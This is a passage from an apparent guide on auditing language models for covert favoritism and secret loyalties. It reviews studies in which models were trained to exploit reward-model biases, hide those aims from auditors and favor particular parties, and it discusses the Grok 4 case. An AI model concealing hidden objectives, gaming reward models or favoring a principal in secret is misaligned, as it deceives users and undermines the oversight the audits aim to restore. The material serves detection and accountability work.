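Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor without a tip could test every plausible principal under every plausible condition. Testing 50 principals under 20 conditions, with 20 runs of each combination, would take 20,000 audits. Each audit is a conversation of several turns that a judge then has to score. Running the same audits on a checkpoint from before the suspect stage would double the total to 40,000.

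They call a brute-force search of this kind computationally prohibitive. That's probably true for an outside group with a small budget, but it's less convincing for a large developer, which may score millions of episodes in a single training run.

Testing 1,000 combinations also creates a multiple-testing problem. Suppose an unbiased model gives a loyal-looking answer in 10% of runs, and a loyal model does so in 50% of runs for the right combination. If the auditor runs each combination 20 times and flags those with at least 8 hits, the full sweep should produce about 0.4 false alarms and has an 87% chance of catching a real loyalty. The auditor can use fewer runs by starting with 5 per combination and giving 20 fresh runs only to those with at least 2 hits. About 80 combinations would pass this screen by chance, so the total drops from 20,000 runs to about 6,600, but the chance of catching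 the loyalty falls to about 71%.

The 50% assumption is generous. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones, the resulting models still showed the loyalty in 56–65% of the researchers' own test conversations, but only 3 of 300 Petri audits elicited it. A sweep with Petri would almost certainly have missed those models. Listing the conditions is also much harder than listing the principals, because an attacker can choose any condition.

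A sweep therefore makes most sense after the records have shortened the list. If the labels or the reward code already point to Halden, testing Halden and five controls under 20 conditions, with 20 runs of each condition, takes 2,400 audits.

### What the training data added in an auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) reports a blind test of how much auditors' access matters. One group at Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this. Invented documents taught the model 52 false facts about reward models, for example that they give any recipe a higher score if it includes chocolate. Training then rewarded the model for acting on 47 of them. It also began to act on the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not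 just 47 separate habits. The experiment didn't test loyalty to a named principal, because the model's aim was to get high scores from reward models.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model:

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Followed an internal feature to them | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Questioned the model, then followed internal features | 31 |
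| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Questioned the model, then searched the data for phrases it used | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Didn't find them | More than 70 |

The documents made up 1 in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample, or about 450, and finding them revealed the cause of the model's odd habits. Team 3 never used the weights in practice, so it succeeded by combining ordinary questioning with the data. Team 4 could also question the model and noticed much strange behavior, but it identified less than 15% of the habits and never found their cause. It could not rule out that someone had trained each habit separately. The training data would have settled that, because it contained no demonstrations of several of the habits.

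The lesson for a favoritism audit is that a suspicious answer from the model is far more useful when the auditor can search the training data for it, but the evidence for this is thin. If one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic, and the teams differed in size. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that spelled out what the model had learned, whereas reversed labels come with no such explanation.

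The researchers also ran the kind of retraining test described above. When they repeated the training without the invented documents, the model showed much less of the behavior, so the documents were one cause of it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used the same documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO on preference pairs, which are closer to the labels an auditor would inspect. The model again acted on the false facts held out of the preference training. Training only on good examples, with no worse answer for comparison, generalized less well. Preference pairs can therefore help instill a general aim, at least in a model that already knows the relevant facts.

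After further training to conceal the aim, the replica almost never revealed it, even to an automated questioner that had been told what the aim was. Two indirect techniques that had sometimes worked on the original model also failed.

### Comparing what two models expect to write

A bias that a model doesn't disclose when questioned may still show in the probabilities it gives to words. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the same ordinary web text through the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often. About 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each are enough, and the method needs only the two models' scores for the next token, not their internal activity.

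On the replica of the auditing-game model, one pass of the method, with no hint of what to look for, produced words related to at least a third of the 52 false facts. These words included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several chemical elements. The results depended on the text used. Spanish and multilingual passages produced color words, which matched a false fact about answers in Spanish that didn't show up with English text.

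An auditor could run the same comparison across the suspect stage and look for principals' names in the list. This might supply the name that Lamerton and Roger's auditors needed, though nobody has reported trying it on a model loyal to a principal. A name on the list would not by itself show favoritism, because training on thousands of even-handed conversations about cloud hosting might raise the scores for every provider's name. Halden's score would have to rise more than those of its controls, and the auditor would still need to find out whether the model praises Halden or merely mentions it. The method could easily miss favoritism expressed through tone.

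### A benchmark with a loyalty in it

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviors with four recipes. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In another, the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

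Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs across all behaviors. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Methods that examine the model's internals helped less than the best prompting tools. Success also depended heavily on how the target was trained. For models that learned from example conversations and then went through the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%.

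The favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers shows how an auditor might learn from the model itself whom it favors. The investigator rarely spotted the favoritism through chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. By following this up, the investigator identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, both with the weaker concealment training. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, a similar technique revealed nothing until the auditors knew the principal, and then worked in at most 10% of attempts on any model. But they tried only ten prompts, each sampled three times, at each level of auditor knowledge, so an auditor shouldn't give up on the technique after a few attempts.

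The overall figures may overstate how well the tools work on loyalty. The preference for Russia was one of six behaviors the researchers used while developing the tools. They also planted every behavior through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than biased rewards spread over a long training run.

Questioning a model also can't replace examining its data. A clean data audit makes hidden favoritism less likely, but it can't replace tests of the model's behavior, because some traits can pass into a model through training data that looks harmless even to a careful reader.

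### Deliberate, careless or accidental

Once an auditor has shown that a model favors a principal, people will want to know whether someone did it on purpose. That can be hard to settle. In July 2025, for example, people discovered that Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's views. xAI called the behavior unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its maker.

If that's right, the favoritism was accidental. The rewards didn't teach it, and the model combined facts about its origin with some idea of whose opinion should count. An auditor could test this by making a copy of Grok believe it belongs to another company. The copy should then consult that company's chief executive instead, much as the models in Lehr and colleagues' experiments favored whatever identity the researchers assigned them. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives other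 reasons to expect unplanned loyalties. Serving its creator is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and pretraining data is full of loyal characters.

The favoritism could also have come from carelessness. Annotators or graders might have tended to prefer answers that matched Musk's views, without anyone checking. The same essay suggests that Grok's behavior may have arisen in roughly this way, with Musk's interests serving as a stand-in for whatever the training rewarded. In that case, the labels or graders would show a tilt, and retraining without it would reduce the behavior. Changing the model's beliefs about its maker might make little difference.

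xAI's statement rules out only a deliberate plan, and it comes from the company under suspicion. The public evidence doesn't include Grok's checkpoints, labels or reward code, so outsiders can't tell carelessness from accident, or confirm that nobody planned it. xAI's explanation does seem plausible, since searching openly for the owner's opinions would be an odd way to design a *secret* loyalty.

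Favoritism that began by accident can become deliberate. If a developer learns that its model favors the chief executive, decides to keep the behavior and tells nobody, it has chosen to conceal the favoritism, whatever first caused it. The auditor should therefore ask when the developer first knew and what it did next.

### Which evidence bears on intent

Evidence helps establish intent only if it's more common in deliberate cases than in innocent ones. Suppose an auditor assumes that 1 in 20 confirmed biases is deliberate, then discovers that the person who made the suspect edit gave a false reason for it. If false reasons are 20 times as common for deliberate edits as for innocent ones, the probability that the bias was deliberate rises from 5% to about 51%. A second, equally strong and independent piece of evidence raises it to about 95%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why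 one suspicious fact is a reason to keep investigating but a poor basis for an accusation.

The edit history is usually the best place to start. A sentence that appeared in the annotator instructions just before a labeling round and disappeared just after it is hard to explain as a drafting error, particularly if the stated reason was "formatting". The log shows which account made the change, which narrows the search, but someone else may have used that account, or the author may have copied a supervisor's wording. An auditor needs to establish who asked for the change and who approved it.

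A bias concentrated in a few annotators' labels can point to particular people. If ten annotators produced all of Halden's extra wins and all ten worked for a firm that Halden owns, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But one confused team can also produce a concentrated bias, and an even spread doesn't show innocence, because a careful wrongdoer would spread the changes evenly.

Concealment is the strongest evidence that the favoritism was deliberate, because people rarely hide an honest mistake before anyone has noticed it. Examples include deleted logs, a misleading commit message or a scoring file with an innocent name. The training data might also show concealment. Marks and colleagues and *AuditBench* both report that their models sometimes or often admitted to the hidden behavior until further training taught them not to. Training examples that teach a model to deny a connection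 with Halden in particular would therefore be very suspicious, but general training not to discuss its instructions would not, because developers commonly do that for ordinary reasons.

Carefully matched counterexamples, like the refusals to side with other politicians in Lamerton and Roger's data, would also be hard to explain as an accident. An honest developer might write refusals of harmful requests, but would have no reason to exempt one politician.

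*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a loyalty is less incriminating when the principal is prominent in the training data, since ordinary training could more easily produce it. An unexplained preference for Elon Musk in a Musk company's model is weaker evidence of intent than one for an obscure middle manager with access to the reward code. The essay also discusses a possible excuse, that someone built a disloyal model for research and its transcripts leaked into the training data. An auditor can check this by asking for the research project's records, which should predate the suspect data.

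Several findings that look incriminating are weak evidence of intent. The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was deliberate, because training can amplify both deliberate and accidental biases. Favoritism benefits the principal by definition, so the benefit doesn't show that the principal arranged it. A biased reward model isn't enough either, because such biases are common in public reward models. A model's confession is weak evidence even of the behavior, since models make things up when asked leading questions. Across Lamerton and Roger's audits with the fixed techniques, an AI judge flagged 106 transcripts as revealing the loyalty, but a manual check confirmed only 71. In *AuditBench*, a technique meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

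### A scale of findings

Auditors should report how much their evidence shows, in terms that readers can compare across audits. The scale below runs from a single odd result to covert favoritism as this reference defines it, which doesn't require intent.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | One test puts the principal outside the range of its matched controls, after correcting for the number of principals tested | Whether the result would recur |
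| Biased signal | The result recurs on fresh pairs, templates or episodes, and blind relabeling or reference models make honest preference and the starting model unlikely causes | Whether the signal changed the trained model |
| Favoritism in the model | The released model favors the principal over its controls on two separate sets of realistic prompts, without a system prompt | What caused it |
| Traced favoritism | The advantage grows across the suspect stage, and retraining without the suspect source removes it when removing something innocent doesn't | Whether the developer disclosed it |
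| Demonstrated covert favoritism | Everything needed for traced favoritism, and no disclosure in the published policies, model documentation or customer terms, after the developer has had a chance to point to one | Whether anyone intended it |

An auditor doesn't have to work through the scale in order. Query access alone is enough to establish favoritism in the model, but not to trace it to its source. An auditor who has the labels but not the model can establish only that the signal is biased. If the developer refused to share the checkpoints, the auditor should report that this refusal limited the finding.

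On the public evidence, Grok 4's behavior falls somewhere between an anomaly and favoritism in the model. By contrast, Lamerton and Roger know their models are loyal because they made them so, but an auditor with query access and no name to test would not have reported even an anomaly.

The report should state intent on a separate line, as unknown, accidental, careless or deliberate, and give the evidence for that judgment. It should use the term "secret loyalty" only for demonstrated covert favoritism that was also deliberate. Tampering can also be deliberate without changing the model. An employee who reversed 100 labels for Halden and then lied about it acted deliberately, even if the penalty for drift was so high that the model never changed. The audit should report this as attempted tampering and a biased signal, and the developer should treat the employee's conduct as seriously as if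 the tampering had worked.
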